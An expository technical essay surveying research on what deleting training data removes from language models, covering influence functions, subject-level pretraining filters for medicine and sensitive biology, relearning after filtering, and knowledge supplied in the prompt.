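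It is not always clear whether a model formed an association during training or inferred it when asked. Mehri and Schütze's models had to give the label for Munich immediately, without written reasoning. Fine-tuning might have linked Munich to "crab" directly, or it might have linked Europe to "crab", and the model then used that link internally when asked about Munich. In either case, the weights contain enough to produce an answer that no training document stated.

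What a developer can promise about a retrained model depends on whether the model infers the deleted fact during training or only when prompted. In both cases, the developer can truthfully say that the model learned nothing from the deleted documents. If the model inferred the fact during training, the developer can't say that the fact is no longer in the model, and searching the retained data for the fact wouldn't reveal the problem. If the model infers the fact only when prompted, that claim is arguably still true, because the model holds only the premises. The developer can't promise in either case that nobody can get the fact out of the model.

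The two cases also call for different tests. Asking for an immediate answer can reveal a conclusion already in the weights, but may miss one that the model needs several written steps to reach. How much a model can infer while answering depends on how long it may reason and what tools it has, and AI systems can now make discoveries that appear in no training document. A deletion that passes a test with short answers can therefore fail later, with the same weights, if someone gives the model more time to reason.

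## Skills that draw on many documents at once

A model has to combine two statements to name Camila's child from facts about her husband, and it doesn't learn how to do that from documents about Camila's family. It likewise learns arithmetic and programming from a huge number of documents, most of which have nothing to do with the question it is answering. Retraining a large model once for each document left out is far too expensive, so researchers use calculus to estimate the documents' contributions from one trained model.

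### Influence functions

The method starts by letting one training example $z$ count slightly more in the average loss, and calculates how the best weights would shift. With $N$ training examples, the estimated effect of one extra copy of $z$ on some quantity $f$ is

$$I(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

- $\theta^*$ stands for the trained weights, and $f$ is whatever the researcher wants to explain, usually the log-probability of a particular answer.
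- $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights.
- $H$, the Hessian, is a table with one row and one column for every weight. It records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse allows a large shift where the loss is nearly flat and only a small one where it curves steeply.
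- $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ records how much $f$ changes with each weight, which turns the shift in weights into a change in the answer.

Removing $z$ should change $f$ by $-I(z)$, because the formula treats the effect of a small change as a straight line.

This estimate can be close for removing one example but far off for removing half the dataset, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the data are ten numbers, five 14s and five −4s, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from the weight. The best weight is the average, 5, and $H$ is 1. The gradient for one of the 14s is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it lowers the weight by 0.9. The true drop is 1.0. For all five 14s, the predictions add up to a drop of 4.5, but the true drop is 9, which takes the weight to −4.

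In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using several approximations. The formula assumes that training reached a single lowest point. Training of large models stops before that point, and many settings of their weights are equally good, so $H$ may have no inverse. They replaced $H$ with a simplified matrix with no negative curvature, and added a small positive number to each diagonal entry so that it has an inverse. The estimate then describes what would happen if the model trained a little on $z$ while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They checked their scores against this local version of the problem, not against retraining, and expect the method to miss larger reorganisations of a network during training.

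The matrix is also far too big to store. An approximation called EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact part would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 17 million in total. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

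Every training document still needs its own gradient, and calculating them for the whole training set would take about as much computation as training did. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only a sample of the training set, which in most experiments contained at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

### Larger models draw on more distantly related text

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One prompt was a word problem about how many hair clips Natalia sold if 48 friends bought them in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, the influential text included a court document about clips in a lift accident, which shares the word "clips" with the problem but contains no relevant mathematics. For the largest, it included a worked trigonometry problem and a passage that adds up how many friends each of four girls has. Another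 prompt was an incomplete binary search program with meaningless variable names. One of the most influential sequences for the largest model was a binary search in another programming language.

Influence across languages also grew with model size. In the smallest model, English passages that strongly influenced an answer in English had almost no influence on the same answer in Korean or Turkish, but in the largest model they had a clear influence. A forget set built by searching for shared words would therefore miss more of the relevant text for a large model than for a small one.

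By contrast, when the task was to complete a sentence with a simple fact about how economists measure inflation, the most influential text often contained the answer, even for the smallest model.

No single sequence had much influence in either case. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. None of the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model had a sequence scoring above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Removing a sequence with a score of 0.1 would lower the answer's probability by only about 10 per cent. But influence was very uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. That 1 per cent is still tens of thousands of sequences in a search of this size.

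The scores also depended on word order. A passage had substantial influence only if the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. Someone who chooses which documents to delete by their influence on one question could therefore miss documents that state the same fact in the opposite order.

### Comparing factual and mathematical questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare facts with reasoning. They studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) from that data, spread evenly over training, and ranked them all by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

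A typical factual question asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. Each model got half of its factual questions right. The reasoning questions were of types that the model solved at least 80 per cent of the time. Both models had the same 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also had 20 sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one had 20 linear equations. The models wrote out their working, and the scores covered the whole answer.

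Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent, for the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where separate documents contained the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
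| Slope questions with a general method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's figure for factual questions is lower because it was asked more obscure ones, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

For the sums, answers were often missing from the top 500 even though they were in the sample. A search of part of the sample found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 sums, and none of these documents had ranked in the top 500. For slopes and equations, the search found answers to only three steps in total, so their absence from the top 500 is much weaker evidence, because they may have been missing from the sample too.

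The most influential documents for slope questions often contained the formula, as mathematics or as a short program, rather than the answers. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found such correlations for three of the four combinations of model and task, and the strongest were for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation.

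They call this kind of content procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to reach an answer rather than the answer itself. The most influential documents also had less influence per unit of information in the answer for reasoning questions than for factual ones, and the difference was larger in the 35B model. The influence of the top documents varied more across factual questions than across reasoning questions, which suggests that for factual questions the models depended on specific, uncommon documents that a sample may or may not include.

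### Deleting the most influential documents

If the formula is right, deleting a set of documents lowers an answer's log-probability by the sum of their scores. The top documents for reasoning questions have lower scores than those for factual questions, so deleting them should impair the model's use of a procedure less than deleting the top documents for a fact impairs its recall of that fact. Nobody has tested this prediction by retraining a large model from scratch, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

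Ruis and colleagues tested whether the scores identify documents that affect accuracy, using fine-tuning because it takes little enough compute to repeat. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or subtraction. They scored the examples by their influence on 50 test questions, removed the top ones, and fine-tuned the original model again five times. Accuracy was 61 per cent after removing 500 random examples and 51 per cent after removing the 500 most influential. With 2,000 examples removed, the figures were 57 and 38 per cent. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 81 per cent after removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples at random and 74 per cent after removing the 2,500 most influential.

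The scores therefore identify examples that matter for accuracy. But DROP tests a skill more than a store of facts, and removing about 6 per cent of the examples lowered accuracy by ten points more than random removal did. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because 8,000 examples contain far less redundancy than a pretraining corpus and the experiment included no comparison with facts. It shows that a skill can depend heavily on its most influential examples when few others can replace them.

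One of Ruis and colleagues' own results also fits the prediction badly. In the 35B model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what they had expected. This may be because a model needs to encounter a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the result may be due to noise, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

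Another problem is that if only a few documents taught the models to answer these questions, a random sample would probably miss them, and every document in it would look unimportant. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and had similar influence across questions of the same type. Simple subtraction and multiplication are also common in training data. Their argument is convincing for school arithmetic, but would be less convincing for a specialised technique that only a few documents describe.

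Leaving attention layers out of the estimate may matter more for skills than for facts, because these layers do work such as copying a number from the question into the next step of a calculation. If training on a document improves a skill mainly by changing the attention layers, an estimate that holds them fixed will score the document too low. Ruis and colleagues also left out fine-tuning data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) adapts influence functions to fine-tuning and scores single steps of worked solutions as well as whole examples.

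### Shared format and shared method

Two questions about slope share a method, but the model's answers to them also have a similar layout. A document could influence both answers because it teaches the method or because it is laid out as numbered steps.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content in fine-tuning data. They put the questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice from A to D, or structured data, and compared the resulting gradients in eight models. On a scale where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, different benchmarks in the same kind of format scored about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0.

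This result does not carry over directly to Ruis and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues compared raw gradients without correcting for curvature, and the answers were mostly a single word or letter. They also note that Ruis and colleagues studied pretraining documents. When Ruis and colleagues ran a control with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but already contained the answer, the correlations mostly disappeared. Still, they found that formatting explained some of the correlation between reasoning questions. A better test would be to pose the same calculation in several layouts, such as prose, a table and code, and check whether the same documents remain influential.

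Similar doubts apply to facts. Sindlinger and colleagues, who retrained models without sentences that pair two names, also used influence functions to find the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences for each fact lost after the removal. Only 19 per cent of these sentences contained both names, and another 66 per cent contained just one, such as Paris without France. Some were little more than a place and a date. The models were small, and the scores favour very short sentences, but a model's knowledge of a fact seems to depend on more text than the documents that state it. If so, the difference between facts and procedures is smaller than the comparison by Ruis and colleagues suggests.

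### When the whole class goes

Many low scores can still add up to a large effect. Suppose that 100,000 documents each raise the log-probability of a correct solution by 0.0001. Deleting one document has no visible effect, but deleting all of them lowers the log-probability by 10, which makes the solution about 22,000 times less likely. This figure assumes that the effects simply add up. The real loss could be much larger, as in the example with ten numbers.

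Code was over-represented among the most influential documents for reasoning questions. Documents from the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared there about ten times as often as in the training data overall, and other sources of code about twice as often. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made correct working less likely. The rankings can't show how well a model would calculate without any code, because deleting all of it would remove both the most helpful and the most harmful documents.

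Sindlinger and colleagues deleted whole classes of examples of four grammatical patterns from the training data of models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct but "I'm playing anymore" is not. Accuracy was the share of such pairs in which the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the largest run, filtering out every sentence that a parser identified as having this pattern lowered accuracy from 86 to 54 per cent. For a pattern in the word order of questions, accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent. Accuracy stayed well above chance for only one of the four patterns, sentences such as "There are few cars", possibly because the filter missed some examples.

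Removing the sentences that supported particular facts from the same training data had lowered the score by less than four percentage points. A general skill was therefore easier to delete than a set of facts, the opposite of what the document scores suggest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the grammar filter removed every example of a pattern, while the fact filter left plenty of other sentences about capitals and birthplaces. The multiple-choice fact test was also scored differently.

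### Procedures that depend on a single document

Some procedures have no redundancy. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure just from reading a description of it during training. Their main experiment had two stages:

1. They fine-tuned open models on the code of 100 invented arithmetic functions, along with examples of the functions applied to particular numbers.
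2. They trained the models on the code of 100 other functions, with no examples.

They then asked the models to apply the second set of functions to new numbers, without the code in the prompt. After training on each piece of code five times, a 14-billion-parameter model got 37 per cent right on average. For models that had been through the first stage, one piece of code was as useful as up to 100 worked examples. The models could sometimes give the right result without writing out any steps, but they were less accurate that way. They were always more reliable with the code in the prompt.

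A model that went through only the first stage is in effect a model retrained without the second set of functions. It could run code but did badly on those functions. So deleting one document can remove a procedure while leaving the general skill of following procedures intact.

A model can learn an invented function only from the documents that contain it. By contrast, textbooks, forums and programs all repeat the slope formula, and a capable model could probably derive it from other mathematics. The effect of deletion therefore depends more on how redundant the information is than on whether it is a fact or a procedure. Ruis and colleagues studied some of the most widely taught procedures, so we can infer little about obscure ones from their results.

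### Skills from data with no subject matter

Some general skills can come from data with no subject matter. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on the output of simple algorithms, such as correctly nested brackets or lists with the repeats removed, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Training on brackets first greatly improved a network's ability to find the value attached to a given marker in a long list. This may be because matching a closing bracket to its opening one also requires looking back for a particular earlier item.

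The improvement was often in the attention layers. Shinnick and colleagues trained a network to copy sequences, then moved it to the list task. It scored about 19 per cent when they moved the whole network, but 99 per cent when they moved only the attention layers and reset the rest. This strengthens the suspicion that influence functions limited to feed-forward layers underestimate what documents contribute to skills.

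In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) continued the work with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In their small-scale tests, training on nested brackets raised accuracy on the list task from about 10 to 98 per cent. Shuffling the symbols in the training sequences removed the benefit, so it came from the structure of the data. They first trained larger models briefly on abstract data, equal to 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the ordinary training data, and then on web text, code or mathematics. All three kinds of model improved. A small code model with this first stage solved some basic programming problems, while the same model without it solved none, even with 80 attempts per problem.

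No filter for dangerous subjects would flag a list of brackets, so skills of this kind would survive almost any deletion by topic. But they are very general, and all the models still had to train on text, code or the task itself before they could do anything useful. The experiments suggest that abstract training may reduce how much of a subject's own literature a model needs, but they do not show that it can replace that literature. With some abstract training first, the models needed 55 per cent as much web text, and 67 per cent as much code, to reach the same loss. If the same holds for specialist subjects, a model with better general skills could learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses.

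## What is lost when a whole subject is removed before training

Deleting one medical document hardly changes a model's medical answers, but deleting all of them does. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar effect with well-covered trivia. Other researchers have since filtered out entire fields before training, and their models lost much more than a few rare facts. These experiments are the strongest evidence against a broad reading of the claim that deletion mainly removes memorized, rarely repeated content.

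### A filter for sensitive biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific papers and practice questions. They wanted a model that knows ordinary biology but not the parts that could also help someone make a biological weapon.

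The strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on sensitive topics. It removed 8.4 per cent of the web pages, or about 35 million, and 9.4 per cent of the documents in the last phase. The forget set was therefore much larger than a few rare documents, and it included a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set, the filter caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on target. A weaker version passed flagged documents to a second classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones.

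The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they went through a little of the retained data twice. O'Brien and colleagues then tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that specialists wrote as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the usual format, the model is given the question with all four options and picks one. In the second format, the model is given the question without the list of options, and a program calculates the probability it assigns to each answer, corrects for length and takes the most probable. Guessing gives 25 per cent in both formats.

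| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Share of the above-chance score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | none |
| Multiple choice, harder to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 58% |
| Multiple choice, easy to guess from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 50% |

With the options hidden, the filtered model did no better than chance. Three other models, trained with different combinations of the strong and weak filters, scored between 25.2 and 26.8 per cent, so the result does not depend on a single training run. Filtering hardly changed general abilities. The average score over four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading was 56.1 per cent for the unfiltered model and between 55.5 and 57.9 per cent for the filtered ones.

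This is good evidence that a model of this size could not work out the missing facts from the biology it still had. It is weaker evidence against the claim about rare content. Many WMDP-Bio questions ask for details from specialist research, which may appear in only a few papers each, and everyone expects deletion to remove such details. The unfiltered model also scored only 11 points above chance with the options hidden, so the test could not detect small amounts of remaining knowledge.

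### Why multiple-choice scores stay higher

Part of the multiple-choice score comes from clues in the options. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent right. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three other language models the options without the questions, and the models still picked the right answer 50 to 55 per cent of the time. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, about a third of the test, and these are the "easy to guess" questions in the table.

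Even without these 405 questions, the test still includes any question that only one or two of the models could guess. A model can also compare the options and rule out those that conflict with general biology. Doing so does use generalized knowledge, but not the knowledge the question was written to test.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with false content, hoping that training on them would make the filtered models know even less. Instead, it often raised their scores. False statements should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the test. Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores, because extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered model and one filtered model by the same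 two points.

The difference between the two formats matters for interpreting a second study, from the AI company Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. Its accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction in accuracy above the 25 per cent chance level, which means about two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy remained.

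Anthropic's result is closer to the one in *Deep Ignorance* than it looks from the headline figures, which show a much smaller effect. On the full multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* also left 54 per cent of the above-chance score. Without a test that hides the answer options, nobody can tell how much of the remaining score in Anthropic's experiment came from knowledge and how much from clever guessing. Chen and colleagues also filtered out a narrower range of material, which leaves more neighbouring science in the retained data.

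A classifier that scores well on labelled examples may still filter training data poorly. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that combined the classifier they eventually chose with the one that had scored best on labelled examples, and it slightly increased the model's score on harmful questions. They suggest that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too different from real training documents.

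### Medicine removed, biology kept

Filters that remove whole documents leave fragments of a subject behind, as GPT-2's French showed. Rathi and Radford measured how much difference this makes by comparing document filters with filters that remove single tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models are too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve. They defined medicine as clinical information, human physiology, disease, neurology and medical genetics. Psychology, public health, pregnancy and childcare stayed in the training data, so the models still saw text on subjects close to medicine.

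The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the pages, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. Only 23 per cent of all pages contained no medical tokens, so well over half the pages stayed in the training data with some medical content. The token filter picks out the medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of the page. The milder form lets the model read the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. The stricter form also replaces them with a blank marker.

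At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model on other sciences and the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Rathi and Radford also asked common health questions and had another language model grade the written answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and document filtering had a smaller effect.

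The filtered models got some answers wrong by generalizing from the data that remained. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms. The filtered models talked about temperature, and one explained that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". They had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" and applied it to the illness.

These answers are better evidence against the broad claim than the WMDP-Bio scores. The model trained without the subject could not explain what a cold is, even though this must be among the most repeated medical facts on the web and deleting any one page about it would have changed nothing.

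### Measuring the gap in compute

A loss figure on medical text is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computation. They took the loss that a filtered model reached on medical text and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The calculation uses the fact that loss falls along a fairly regular curve as models and datasets grow:

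1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the computation used.
2. Train a filtered model with computation $C$ and record its loss on the same text.
3. Read off the curve the computation $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model has that loss.
4. Divide $C$ by $C_b$ to get the slowdown.

A slowdown of 1 would mean that a model learns medicine as well from the retained data as from the full data. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering.

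These ratios can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. After document filtering, the model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model with 330 million. After token filtering, it was about as good as an ordinary model with 22 million, which was trained on far less text, though some of that text was medical.

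The slowdown also grew with scale, which bears directly on the idea that larger models fill the gap by generalizing better. Suppose that the unfiltered models' loss on medical text follows $L_b = aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered models' loss follows $L_f = bC^{-\beta}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{C}{C_b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improved at medicine more slowly with scale than unfiltered ones ($\beta < \alpha$), so the slowdown grew with model size. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, a hundred times more computation would make the slowdown ten times larger. If both kinds of model had improved equally fast ($\beta = \alpha$), the slowdown would have been the same at every size. It would have shrunk if larger models had been increasingly able to reconstruct the subject ($\beta > \alpha$).

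There are two reasons not to take the figure of 7,000 too literally. The largest model in the main series used about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the matching unfiltered model seems to lie outside the measured range. Loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them low probability regardless of its medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this bias, which is why they added the exams and health questions.

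The third reason is that the slowdown can grow even if the gap in loss does not. As models improve, each further reduction in loss takes more computation, so a constant gap corresponds to an ever larger ratio of computation. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the loss itself for a similar document filter on medicine. Compared with unfiltered models, the loss on correct answers to medical questions was higher by 1.39 at 113 million parameters, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at about one billion. On this evidence, the absolute gap shows no clear trend over a ninefold increase in model size.

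Removing medicine also affected biology, a neighbouring subject. In the same measurements, at the largest size, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.44, about a third of the increase for medicine, while the loss on other subjects rose by only 0.03. Deleting a subject removes whatever a model learns less well from the remaining data alone, which here included a noticeable amount of biology.

Rathi and Radford's tests of imperfect filters fit what is known about redundancy. When they mislabelled some tokens at random, a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and each further rise had a smaller effect. When they left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered, the slowdown shrank about tenfold. A model can evidently learn much of a well-covered subject from a fraction of its text, and the large losses appear only when nearly all of that text is gone.

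### How fast a filtered model relearns

Researchers can also test what knowledge a model still has by training it on the missing subject and measuring how quickly it learns. A few training steps might bring the knowledge back if earlier training had only hidden it, but a model that never had it has to learn it from the new text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on about 24,000 papers on the removed topics, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models relearned slowly. The researchers estimate that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models whose knowledge had been suppressed after ordinary training. After further training on Wikipedia articles, which were not chosen to teach the answers, the suppressed models quickly recovered their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change.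 The suppressed models must therefore still have had the knowledge in their weights.

However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of these models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage in relearning can disappear or reverse. Relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of how much information a filter removed, but the low scores measured before any relearning do not depend on it.

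*DETER* gives another reason for caution. Glarou and Jaggi trained their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For the model with about a billion parameters, this took only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, compared with about 20 billion in the original training.

This looks very different from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies test different abilities. Answering a specialist question requires knowing the particular fact, whereas predicting the text of a medical paper depends partly on style, such as how papers report trials or lay out results, and 100,000 tokens may be enough to learn that. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and had not specialised in this style either. A filtered model can probably match the unfiltered model's loss on papers while still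 knowing much less medicine.

Even so, the retained data must have provided most of the preparation, because a network with random weights could not learn to read medical papers from one novel's worth of text. Glarou and Jaggi also found that larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts (100,000, down from 130,000), even though those counterparts were better. Larger filtered models did not know more medicine relative to their unfiltered counterparts, but they learned it at least as quickly as smaller ones. Generalized knowledge seems to help a model learn a missing subject more than it makes up for the subject's absence.

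The main purpose of *DETER* was to slow this relearning. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. This method goes beyond deletion because the model trains against the removed documents, so its weights depend on their contents.

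### Information supplied in the prompt

Removing a subject from the training data removes a model's knowledge of it, but the model can still understand text about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered model.

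Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted this for any form of deletion, however perfect. They divide knowledge into basic facts, which they call axioms, and concepts built from them, which they call theorems. Their illustration uses animals:

- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

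Suppose a developer deletes everything about tigers from the training data. The remaining data still covers cats and the meanings of "big" and "striped", so a user can define a tiger in one sentence of the prompt, and the model can then reason about tigers as it could have without the deletion. To prevent this, the developer would also have to delete "big" or "striped", and then the model could no longer recognise a zebra.

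A better deletion method can't solve this problem, because the retrained model has it too. Shumailov and colleagues, who set aside deletion for privacy, conclude that deletion is not enough to control what a model can be used for. They think developers will also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. O'Brien and colleagues found some support for combining methods. Filtering the training data alone did not make their models worse at using sensitive abstracts in the prompt, but adding a suppression technique after training did.

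In the notation of premise 2, the difference $s(D) - s(R)$ depends on the task as well as the forget set. It was large for questions asked without notes, but small for the same kind of question with the abstract attached. A model can therefore lack knowledge of a subject and still be able to answer questions about it when given the relevant text.

How much this weakens filtering depends on where the information comes from. Someone who already has the right paper may gain little from a model that can read it, and O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a model. But understanding a difficult paper is often harder than finding it. The animal example is easier than most real cases, because a single sentence supplies everything missing. A user who has to explain an entire field to a model must already know what to include.

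### No information about the deleted documents

Rosati and colleagues state precisely what complete filtering guarantees. They imagine a developer who draws a safe dataset $D_S$ and a harmful dataset $D_H$ independently of each other, removes all of $D_H$, and trains on the rest to get weights $\Theta$. The mutual information $I(D_H; \Theta)$ measures how much someone who inspects the weights could learn about which harmful documents the developer had drawn. Training used only $D_S$, which is independent of $D_H$, so

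$$I(D_H; \Theta) = 0.$$

A model can know a great deal about a subject even if its weights contain no information about a particular sample of documents on it. Suppose the forbidden subject is bicycle repair and the developer removes a random collection of repair guides. However capable the model is, its weights then contain no information about which guides were in that collection. But if the safe data include books on mechanics and a few descriptions of how bicycles work, the model may still be able to explain how to fix a slipping chain.

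In a second toy case, a model lacks a skill entirely but can learn it in one training step. The input is +1 or −1, the right answer is the same number, and the model multiplies the input by a single weight $a$. With $a = 0$, the output is always 0, whatever the right answer is. The average loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, so one training step of size 1 moves the weight from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. It learns this quickly because the input already contains the information the task needs. In a language model, the retained data can similarly build internal representations that make a missing subject easy to learn.

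Rosati and colleagues use these examples to argue that a developer can't certify a model as safe against retraining by proving only that it contains no harmful information. They accept that filtering may still make the subject harder to learn in practice. Their independence assumption also usually doesn't hold for real data, because web pages quote and paraphrase one another, so the retained data contain some information about the particular documents removed.

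### Small models and subjects with clear borders

The largest model of publicly known size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues say it was not competitive even with other models of that size. The finding that larger models don't fill the gap comes from models with 1.8 billion parameters or fewer. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

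That concern is reasonable, because larger models can learn a fact from fewer mentions. O'Brien and colleagues call for tests at several scales to see how well filtering works on more capable models.

The tests also required mainly direct answers, and none of these experiments examined a model that can reason at length before replying. They therefore measure what is in the weights much better than what a model could derive from it. This hardly matters for a small model, which cannot derive much, but it could matter a great deal for current systems. The results for cold and Covid provide little evidence about what a strong reasoner could work out if it were trained on all of biology except medicine.

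Medicine and multiple-choice biology are also only stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. They show whether a model knows a subject's facts, but using those facts in practice is a different and harder task. A model could pass the questions and be of little practical help, or fail them and still help with steps that need only general laboratory or engineering knowledge.

The last limit is the choice of subject. Medicine and virology have large technical vocabularies, which is why a list of 6,178 terms could find nearly all the relevant papers in a labelled set. Removing the flagged documents did little harm elsewhere because texts on most other subjects don't need those words. Even for medicine, the boundary was partly arbitrary. Rathi and Radford included virology but not epidemiology, and a different choice would have changed both what the filter removed and what the model could still infer.

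The choice between a narrow filter and a broad one is harder when the subject is less distinct from others. In Anthropic's experiments, filtering too aggressively mainly hurt the models' ability in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford tried removing between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, and the more they removed, the worse the models became at everything outside the target subject. Larger models partly made up for this by learning more from the remaining text. That ability could also help them recover harmful skills after a narrow deletion.

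## Which hazardous knowledge deletion can and cannot remove

Hazardous knowledge is more varied than medicine and specialist biology. It ranges from single measurements in obscure papers to textbook chapters and practical skills. Developers also worry about propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text, which are hardly knowledge at all. Four questions help to predict what deletion does in each case:

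1. How many independent sources teach it? If only a few documents do, the filter has little to catch. If thousands do, the model may still learn it from the ones that the filter misses.
2. Does it follow from knowledge that the developer has to keep? A model can work out some facts from others, and few developers would delete chemistry or programming to prevent that.
3. Is it a specific fact or a transferable skill? Relatively few documents state any one fact. A model practises a skill on many subjects, so a filter for one subject leaves most of the practice material in place.
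4. Can a user simply supply it? If the missing piece fits in a prompt, or the model can look it up, deletion makes little difference.

The answers to the first three questions affect what a retrained model can do unaided, while the answer to the last affects how much the missing knowledge matters in practice.

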